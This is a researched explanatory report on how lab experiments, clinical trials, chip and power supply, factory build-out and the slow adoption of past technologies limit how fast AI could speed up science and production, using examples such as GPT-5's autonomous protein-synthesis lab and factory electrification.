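Biologists can make a protein without living cells by adding DNA to a mixture of cell extract, salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design mixtures and tested them in an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible, and measured how much each mixture had produced by its glow.

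GPT-5 designed experiments on plastic plates that each held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the ingredients, usually left the plates for 20 hours at 30°C, and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher.

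Ginkgo's staff still had to write the robots' protocols, prepare and load the ingredients, and buy new ones that GPT-5 had suggested. In some early plates, copies of the same mixture gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several so that the robots could dispense them accurately, which brought the typical variation down to 17%.

The results improved sharply in the fourth round, after GPT-5 gained access to the web, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and the staff supplied better DNA and better cell extract. Because these changes happened together, the project cannot show how much of the saving came from GPT-5's designs.

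It does offer a small test of whether judgement can replace experiments. In the first three rounds, another AI model played a senior scientist and scored each design before the laboratory ran it. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so the scores gave no obvious way to decide which designs to skip.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried to make 12 other proteins with one of the best mixtures, six appeared in amounts large enough to see in a standard laboratory test.

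### What automation saves in one cycle

Suppose a team working by hand takes 60 hours, including nights, to analyse its results and design the next experiment, and another 16 hours to handle the samples. The mixture then needs 20 hours to react. The first two figures are invented, but 20 hours is the usual reaction time in the protein project.

| Hours per cycle | By hand | AI decides | AI decides, robots handle | The same, with a 6-hour reaction |
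|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handling | 16 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaction | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 96 | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Speed compared with working by hand | 1 | 2.6 | 4 | 9.6 |

After AI and robots have cut the cycle to 24 hours, the reaction takes 20 of them. Removing the other four hours would raise the speed only from 4 to 4.8 times the original. A shorter reaction would help much more, and Ginkgo ran some plates for six hours with shaking. But a shorter run is useful only if it still shows which mixture is best. The wait can also be longer than 20 hours, and some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

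Automation can also increase the number of samples in each cycle. If the robots handle 100 times as many samples as the team did, the laboratory in the third column produces 400 times as many results a week but completes only four times as many cycles. A researcher testing a long list of known candidates gets the full 400-fold gain, while one who needs each result before choosing the next experiment gets closer to a fourfold gain. A-Lab's 100-fold speed probably comes largely from running many samples at once and around the clock, since its furnaces still need hours for each batch.

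In practice, laboratories run far slower than biology allows. Six 20-hour reactions, run one after another, take five days, but the protein project lasted six months. Even its last three rounds, which went faster, averaged about 20 days each. The laboratory had to run as many as 146 plates through its instruments in a round, and staff needed time between rounds to find ingredients and improve the cell extract. More equipment and better robots could remove much of that delay, so AI might speed up such work another tenfold or more before reaction time became the main obstacle.

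### What companies and governments have built so far

Periodic Labs, a Californian start-up, is building automated laboratories to supply data for its AI models. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company argues that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for science, and that laboratories produce data found nowhere else, including the results of failed experiments.

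Periodic raised $300 million in 2025 and released its first model in September 2026, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). The model, Periodic Neon, has about a trillion parameters and was further trained on data from the company's own laboratory. It interprets X-ray patterns, a task that critics had identified as a weak point of A-Lab, and it outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. Periodic co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk was an author of the A-Lab paper. Better analysis would make an automated laboratory's results more trustworthy, but it does not shorten the experiments.

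AI agents are also starting to run instruments. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an agent from Northeastern University that sets up X-ray experiments and changes its approach as results arrive. The team published the work in July 2026.

Without laboratories, AI may only produce a longer list of things to test. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, AI models search by computer for electrically insulating materials that could carry heat out of stacked chips. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of four candidates per run, and the other six models averaged between 1.3 and 3.4. Across all seven models, only one candidate had a plausible recipe for making it. The company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory.

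Several larger programmes are planned. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said it would set up an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, with robots making and measuring hundreds of materials a day. By comparison, A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes a day in its 2023 trial. Newsroom America reports that on December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that will use Lila Sciences' robotic laboratories to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials.

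In autumn 2025, the US Department of Energy announced its Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI (AZoM, *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission*, 2026). The programme grew to nearly 300 research projects in its first year, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which cites Bloomberg. AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026) describes a project led by SLAC, one of the department's laboratories, to build a shared platform for self-driving laboratories. Budgets and project counts show how seriously governments and companies take the idea, but they do not measure how much faster the science will go.

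### When the experiment is a person

Robots can prepare a drug overnight, but a trial lasts as long as the drug takes to show its effects in people. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. The table gives general figures from the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Typical length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
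| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work, and what are the rarer side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and test in animals, six years to pass its trials and one year to review. If AI made the first stage instantaneous, the total would fall from 12 years to seven. Halving the length of the trials as well would reduce it to four.

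AI could also produce more drugs without shortening any trial. By the figures in the table, only about 6% of drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three phases. If better design doubled the success rate in phase 2, about twice as many drugs would pass all three phases for the same number entering phase 1.

The early evidence is mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed AI-discovered drugs that had finished trials by the end of 2023. Of 24 drugs, 21 succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, where a drug has to show signs of treating the disease, four of ten succeeded, which is close to normal. With only ten drugs, though, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

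Rentosertib is one of the best-documented examples of a drug designed with AI. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. In a phase 2 trial published in 2025, 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Patients often live for three to five years after diagnosis, so a 12-week trial could not show whether the drug helps them live longer.

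A surrogate measure sometimes gives an earlier answer. For example, doctors can see within weeks whether a drug reduces the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, instead of waiting years to count deaths. But surrogates can mislead. In the late 1980s, a large American trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats found that two of them increased deaths among heart attack survivors. AI might find better surrogates in existing medical records, but someone would still have to confirm that they predict what happens to patients.

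Larger trials can finish sooner when they need to record a set number of events. Suppose 1% of participants have a heart attack each year and the trial needs 200 heart attacks. A trial with 10,000 participants would take two years, and one with 40,000 would take six months. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine trial, which enrolled about 43,000 people, began its main phase in late July 2020 and had recorded 170 cases of the disease by mid-November. But a six-month trial of 40,000 people cannot reveal a side effect that takes two years to appear.

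Regulators could save more time by letting trial phases overlap and reviewing data as they arrive, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines. They could also approve drugs earlier and watch for harm afterwards. Patients would then get effective drugs sooner, but more of them would take drugs that turned out to be useless or dangerous. AI could reduce that risk by making the monitoring faster and more thorough.

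### What it takes to build one

Laboratory instruments are usually designed for people to operate. A-Lab's team had to build a fake finger so that a robot could start one machine, and had other parts custom-made. Ginkgo puts each instrument on a cart with its own robot arm and links the carts with a track. Staff can rearrange the carts for a new kind of experiment, but someone still has to write the protocol for each new task.

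According to Smith and colleagues, reagents and disposable supplies become the main cost once robots do the handling. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the previous record mixture. A lack of supplies can also prevent a lab from testing an AI's suggestions. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have made production cheaper, but Ginkgo could not buy most of them.

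Good records require a standard format as well as sensor data. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received the batch numbers of ingredients, the robots' dispensing errors and the actual time each plate spent in the incubator. Without such details, software can attribute a poor result to the recipe when a bad batch of ingredients caused it. A shared format for designs also helped to catch errors before they wasted materials, and only two of 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, every mixture contained only glucose and ribose because of a mistake in converting units.

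Building a laboratory takes longer than using one that exists. Liam Fedus left OpenAI in March 2025 to start Periodic Labs, which released its first model about 18 months later. OpenAI published the protein results six months after releasing GPT-5, because Ginkgo already had the robots, staff and software needed for the experiments. If a software intelligence explosion took less than a year, most of its early experiments would have to use laboratories that were already running when it began.

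## How fast can the chips, power and factories be built?

New chips and power supplies give AI companies more compute for training and experiments, so the speed at which they can be built helps determine how fast AI can improve itself. Factories and robots matter later, because a better battery or machine tool has little effect until someone can make it in quantity.

### What a new data centre has to wait for

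An AI data centre needs specialised chips, fast memory to supply them with data, a building with heavy cooling, and as much electricity as a city. The table gives lead times from 2026, mostly from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports the IEA's comparison of data centres with power lines, and *The IEA Weighs in* gives the agency's figures for memory, transformers and turbines.

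| Item | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| High-end memory | 1–2 years |
| Chip factory | About 2 years, sometimes much longer |
| Data centre | 2–3 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| High-voltage line or substation | Roughly 4–6 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |

The chip manufacturer TSMC took more than three years to bring its first Arizona factory from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024.

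These times overlap, so a data centre can open only when the slowest item is ready. A developer who orders everything on the same day might finish the building in year three and get the substation in year five. Hiring twice as many builders would finish the building earlier, but the data centre would still have to wait for the substation.

### What money has and has not shortened

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* expected a further 75% rise in 2026. This spending has sped up construction. The agency's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Another 93 large sites under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak.

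Spending also eased one shortage in chipmaking. Advanced packaging, the last stage of production, joins a processor to its memory. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025, when a lack of capacity was still holding back AI chip production. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) still lists packaging among the bottlenecks, but memory has become a tighter one. Each gigabyte of the memory that AI chips use takes up three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 because the factories that would end it are still being built.

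Extra spending has helped least with the power supply. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, which lengthened the wait for them. Some American developers plan to generate electricity on site instead of using the grid, but they have to wait for the same turbines. For a reliable supply, they also have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than they need. Only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site power were under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

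Memory supply limits how many AI servers manufacturers can make, and power grids limit where customers can switch them on. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) calls grids the real bottleneck, ahead of AI chips. But analysts estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until the end of 2027, which is close to the rate at which the IEA expects companies to install them. Fixing the grid alone would therefore not allow much faster growth before 2028.

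Part of the wait for a grid connection is procedural, and AI or better rules could shorten it. Grid operators have to study each large project before they connect it, and speculative applications lengthen the queue. In Texas, large users had asked for more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts over 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects worldwide, including power stations and batteries as well as data centres. It estimates that flexible connection rules and equipment that gets more out of existing lines could let up to 1,600 of those gigawatts join the grid in the near term. With a flexible connection, a data centre might agree to cut its demand during the few hours a year when the grid is full.

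Although investment has soared, the International Energy Agency's forecast of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030 has hardly changed. In April 2026 the agency projected 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025, and said this was close to its projection of a year earlier. In November its main annual forecast, the World Energy Outlook, raised the figure to about 1,000. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) notes that the higher figure is based on governments' stated policies. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) adds that the agency sees an urgent need for more investment in grids.

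These forecasts still imply fast growth in computing. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. If the computation done per unit of electricity also rose by 40% a year, the world's AI computing would grow by about 75% a year. At that rate, it would increase by only about a third during a software intelligence explosion that took six months, but would reach about nine times its starting level during one that took four years. Over four years, construction could therefore considerably ease a shortage of experimental compute.

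### Why each feedback loop is slower than the one before

Besides the software loop, Forethought describes two loops through which AI could increase its own computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print chips). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

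| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making a new stock of chips: many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

If a new chip design took 18 months to reach data centres in large numbers, an AI company could train six models in the meantime.

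AI is also likely to take over the three kinds of work in the same order. AI companies can observe their own researchers, but much of what chip engineers know passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. Chip research also covers more varied tasks and needs physical experiments, and chip production would need advanced robots as well.

Forethought thinks the slower loops, hardware and production, are more likely than software to accelerate once they are fully automated. Software research may run out of easy improvements. In hardware, each past doubling of research effort has yielded about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. In production, twice as many robots can build about twice as many new robots, so growth can continue without a stream of new ideas, and any improvement in the robots' design makes it accelerate. Forethought's percentages are very rough and ignore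 regulation and conflict, and the one for software depends on the returns to AI research, which are disputed.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much chip efficiency and production could grow. Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at roughly ten erasures per operation, ordinary computing could reach about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is a three-millionfold gain, though only about 200-fold looks possible with current kinds of chip. For production, they put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and suppose that it could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, so together the two would allow production to grow 300,000-fold.

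Chip production could double about 18 times before it reached this limit. That would take 18 years at one doubling a year, and more than 70 at one every four years. For decisions in the next decade, the time each doubling takes matters far more than the limit.

### When robots build robots

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can do the work of expanding it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) divides it into three phases:

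- AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a headset and telling a novice what an expert would do next. Hadshar and Davidson think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With existing physical technology, they estimate, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
- Machines build things atom by atom. Such machines might eventually double in number within days or weeks.

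Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses weekly doubling, along with the limits that natural resources might impose.

The prediction that doubling times will shrink relies partly on experience curves. For many products, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total past output doubles. If robots' doubling time followed the same pattern, starting at one year and falling 20% with each doubling, ten doublings would take four and a half years instead of ten. The stock would then be about a thousand times larger, and the next doubling would take 39 days. Superintelligent designers might learn ten times as much from each robot built. On the same curve, that would give a one-time reduction of about half in the doubling time.

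Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for robots in a different way. Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it has. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. If robots do all the work, the economy can make every input it needs, including the workers. Binder then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

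Binder estimates that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because nobody would be available to staff the new factories, so it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

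The result assumes no new technology, and it changes little if robots and their chips cost ten times as much. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it worked at a quarter of a person's speed, that would take six months. Price is therefore a smaller obstacle than ability, and today's robots still fail at most household tasks. Binder assumes that AI able to do any remote job could also control a robot well, which is a strong assumption while so little of the necessary training data exists.

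Growth would also start slowly, because autonomous robots and the machines that make them are scarce. In Binder's model, total economic output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, and two more to double again. Investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive.

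### Are the doubling times too short or too long?

Some critics argue that Forethought's estimates are too cautious. A reader on the website LessWrong asked why *The Industrial Explosion* treated the breeding speed of living things as an upper limit for machines, since there is no reason evolution would have produced the fastest possible design. David Manheim objected to the essay's assumption that workers' abilities follow a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output by more than the essay estimates. That seems more plausible for engineers than for bricklayers, whose speed depends on their bodies as well as their knowledge.

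History suggests that growth could also be slower than the estimates imply. Models of accelerating growth that closely fit earlier centuries predict much faster growth for the past 40 years than the world has had. Binder would reply that people could not manufacture more workers during those years, and that robots remove this limit. That reply weakens the objection only if robots can do all the work.

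Binder argues that a few tasks robots can't do would not limit production much at first. If people had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. But this calculation leaves out training time. If the remaining task were installing high-voltage equipment, most of those workers would need years to qualify, and growth would slow long before it reached 20-fold.

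Lead times are a further difficulty. The industry tables record what a factory costs, and Binder's version with construction delays adds the time to build it. But a five-year wait for a turbine happens because a few manufacturers have full order books, and they may hesitate to expand if they doubt demand will last. An industrial explosion would remove that doubt. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, an interview with Binder, also points out that people in a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A power station that only has to last five years could be simpler and quicker to build than one designed for 50.

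It makes a great difference whether such waits occur once or at every doubling. The table starts with 10,000 robots.

| Years | Stock doubles every year | Stock doubles every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 57,000 |
| 20 | 10 billion | 320,000 |
| 40 | Far beyond any use | 10 million |

A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or about ten years if each doubling takes one year and 40 if each takes four. A single three-year delay at the start would extend the ten years to 13, but adding three years to every doubling would extend them to 40.

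### How fast production has grown before

The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output rose 16-fold in four years, doubling each year on average. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in spring 1941. The plant assembled its first bombers in autumn 1942 and was finishing about one an hour by 1944.

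Aircraft makers could grow this fast because they took workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy, including a car industry that had stopped making cars for civilians. The whole economy grew by only about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, a rate that would double it in roughly five years. The wartime expansion fits Binder's picture of an early build-out, in which one industry multiplies while total output takes years to double. It doesn't test the later stage, because the aircraft produced couldn't be used to build more factories.

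Peacetime industries have come close to the same speed. China made about 1.4 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2020 and almost 13 million in 2024, doubling output about every 15 months. Electricity generation has grown more slowly. China took about six years to double it in the early 2000s, one of the fastest expansions on record, and Binder's four years would be faster.

The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years of AI being able to do people's cognitive work. Going from 13,000 a year to 13 million takes ten doublings, so production would have to double every six months to get there in five years, twice as fast as wartime aircraft production did.

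Carmakers could make it easier to build humanoid robots, which use similar motors, batteries and electronics to cars, and the world already builds about 90 million vehicles a year. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Demand has been the bigger constraint. Factories installed roughly 540,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, hardly more than in 2021, because each needed costly programming for a narrow job. If AI made robots useful for most manual work, manufacturers would have a reason to expand as fast as they could, but they would then compete with data centres for chips, memory and electrical equipment.

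## How long did earlier technologies wait for the assets they depended on?

Even when factories can supply a new machine in quantity, its buyers may gain little until they have rebuilt their workplaces, retrained their staff or found cheap power. The equipment, skills or organisation that a new technology needs before it brings much benefit are called complementary assets.

The economist David Teece popularized the term "complementary assets" in a 1986 paper about who profits from an invention. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, gives the example of EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and established suppliers of medical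 equipment were better at providing them.

Some complementary assets are generic. A running-shoe company can use ordinary factory equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles. Other assets have little use without the invention, such as the specialised repair shops that Mazda's rotary engine needed. Teece calls these assets cospecialised.

Teece used this distinction to predict who would profit from an invention. If the invention is easy to copy, much of the money goes to whoever owns the scarce assets around it. How long the public waits depends on which assets are missing and how long they take to build, and little on who owns them. Hospitals still got their scanners, for example, even though EMI lost its market. Cospecialised assets are the most likely to be missing, since nobody wants to pay for a repair shop before there are engines to repair. Teece adds that companies put off buying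 specialised equipment until it is clear which design will win.

### One motor in place of one steam engine

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in 1990 with the history of the electric motor. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and the first central power stations from the early 1880s, but by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

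Factories were also slow to change. The table combines figures from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of the power driving American factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
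| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

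The first factories to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. In a Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Some factories then divided the shafting into short sections, each with its own motor, and typically saved 20% to 25% of their coal. But Devine found that energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

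Giving each machine its own motor changed much more. Managers could place machines in the order the product needed them, so workers no longer carried materials back and forth. Removing the shafts made room for overhead cranes. New factories could have a single storey and lighter walls, and one department could stop for alterations while the others kept working. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers.

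Engineers therefore knew about the main benefit some 20 years before most factories had it. David's explanation is that the old factories still worked. Suppose, with invented prices, that an old factory spends $90 on wages, materials and fuel for each item it makes. A new electric factory would spend $80, plus $15 to pay for the building and machines, or $95 in total. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeps running it. Someone starting from nothing would choose the electric one, because a new factory of the old type would cost $105 per item. Electrification then spreads only as fast as the industry grows or its old buildings wear out. If running costs in the electric factory fell to $70, its total would be $85, and the owner would save money by scrapping the old factory at once.

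Architects and engineers also had to work out the new layouts for many industries, and electricity was expensive in most places until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power companies began to cut their prices.

Productivity surged only after the First World War. David and Wright report that manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. They credit the motor, but also higher wages and high investment. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise real industrial wages to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to save labour. High investment meant many new factories.

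*The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) found that American productivity grew more slowly between 1899 and 1941 than earlier estimates suggested, though the growth was still spread across many industries. Studies of this kind attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s to electricity.

### Slow managers or missing power lines?

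*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses reports on individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, including 714 cotton mills, whereas David had to rely on national totals. When a mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10% relative to mills that did not. Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain, so most of it probably came from better layouts. Mills that ran entirely on electricity did much better than those that kept some steam or water power.

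This supports David's account of why the motor mattered, although the gain is smaller than in the reports Crocker collected from satisfied customers. Damron also found that factories outside textiles were more likely to have electrified if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Many of the others had no power company to buy from.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) disputes the long delay. Electricity was slow to reach most of the country, but it brought benefits quickly where it was available. The study covers large urban counties from 1890 to 1940 and compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, both near hydroelectric plants and far from them. Near the plants, the industries that needed more power were already pulling ahead by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had also invested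 in more equipment and changed their mix of jobs. The long delay reappeared when the study compared industries without considering location.

If that is right, the wait for power lines explains more of the delay, and managers' habits explain less. Both accounts can still be partly true. By 1920, being near a hydroelectric plant had given industries that used a lot of power a lead of about 10% over those that used less, well below what manufacturing as a whole gained in the following decade. Factories could have benefited early from cheap power and some reorganisation, and much more later from buildings designed around the motor.

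Britain's experience also suggests that the power supply mattered. British power companies were small and scattered, and the country built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as much as American ones did. David and Wright think Britain caught up quickly because a country that adopts a technology later can avoid the pioneer's mistakes.

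### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganising a company takes work that statisticians mostly do not count as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this can distort productivity figures. Productivity is understated while companies invest in training, software and new ways of working, and its growth is overstated when the investment produces returns. On a graph, the dip and later rise resemble the letter J.

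Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to train colleagues, write software and redesign the work. Output falls to 90 units a year, so productivity appears to drop by 10%, although the company also produces ten units' worth of know-how each year. In the third year all 100 workers go back to making goods, and the new methods raise output to 120. Measured productivity then rises by 33%, from 90 to 120. If the know-how is counted as output, the gain is 20%, from 100 to 120.

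In this example the official figure eventually catches up, but in a whole economy it can stay too low for decades if companies keep increasing their hidden investment. In a 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. The effect of investment in AI was still small then, but growing.

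A dip in productivity does not prove that a rise will follow, since a company that spends two years on software nobody uses would have the same dip. Better evidence comes from following companies after they adopt a technology, as McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson did in a 2025 study of American manufacturers. Those that introduced AI between 2017 and 2021 became less productive at first, and the drop was largest at older companies. Over a longer period, the early adopters tended to grow faster. They mostly used AI to predict faults or inspect products, which requires sensors and clean data. An AI that works through ordinary office software might therefore cause a smaller dip.

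### How long technologies take to cross borders

The motor is one case, and historians tend to write about the dramatic ones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, an estimate Comin and Hobijn later revised to 45. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

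In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how quickly countries that use a technology less catch up with those that use it more. The lagging countries caught up three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones. For example, a gap that shrinks by 3% a year takes about 23 years to halve, while one that shrinks by 9% a year takes a little over seven.

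The 45-year average is a poor guide to AI because it includes countries that were at war or too poor to buy a technology for decades after its invention. The trend towards faster adoption may also look steeper than it is, because a technology invented 20 years ago cannot yet have a recorded delay of 50 years.

A technology's arrival in a country is also different from its widespread use there. One modern factory in a capital city counts as arrival but does little to raise the country's average income. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) studied 25 major technologies and found that poor countries have been closing the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopt them. But the gap in how widely they eventually use them has grown, and this accounts for much of the difference in income between countries.

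### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design about two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March. On December 2, Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, and by the end of 2021 health workers had given about nine billion doses across all Covid-19 vaccines.

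The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 arrived quickly because most of the assets they depended on already existed. In 2005 researchers had published a way to alter RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, so that the body would tolerate it. A drug approved in 2018 carried RNA into cells in fatty particles similar to those in the vaccines. Scientists working on related viruses had learned how to hold the target protein in the right shape. Hospitals had staff who could run large trials, and most countries had a system for giving vaccinations. The first approval came less than 11 months after the virus was sequenced and 15 years after the RNA discovery.

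Companies still had to build some things, such as production lines for the fatty particles and a supply chain that could keep the Pfizer vaccine at about −70°C. Governments sped this up by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This spending would have achieved much less without the underlying science.

Fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and many poor countries lacked the staff and refrigeration to distribute the doses they received.

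An AI that could design a vaccine in two seconds would have saved two days in 2020. It could have saved far more time before 2020 by finding the change to RNA or the right shape for the protein years earlier. It might also have helped plan the production lines.

### Would AI have to wait as long as the motor?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, first using those products, and changing organisations and laws to make that use productive. They argue that rapid progress in methods does not automatically speed up the later steps, which depend on how quickly people and institutions change. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars.

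The history of the motor cannot be used to predict how quickly later technologies will spread. David calculated that the share of factory power from motors on the factory floor grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. David and Wright warn that such resemblances are probably coincidences and that the path of a new technology depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

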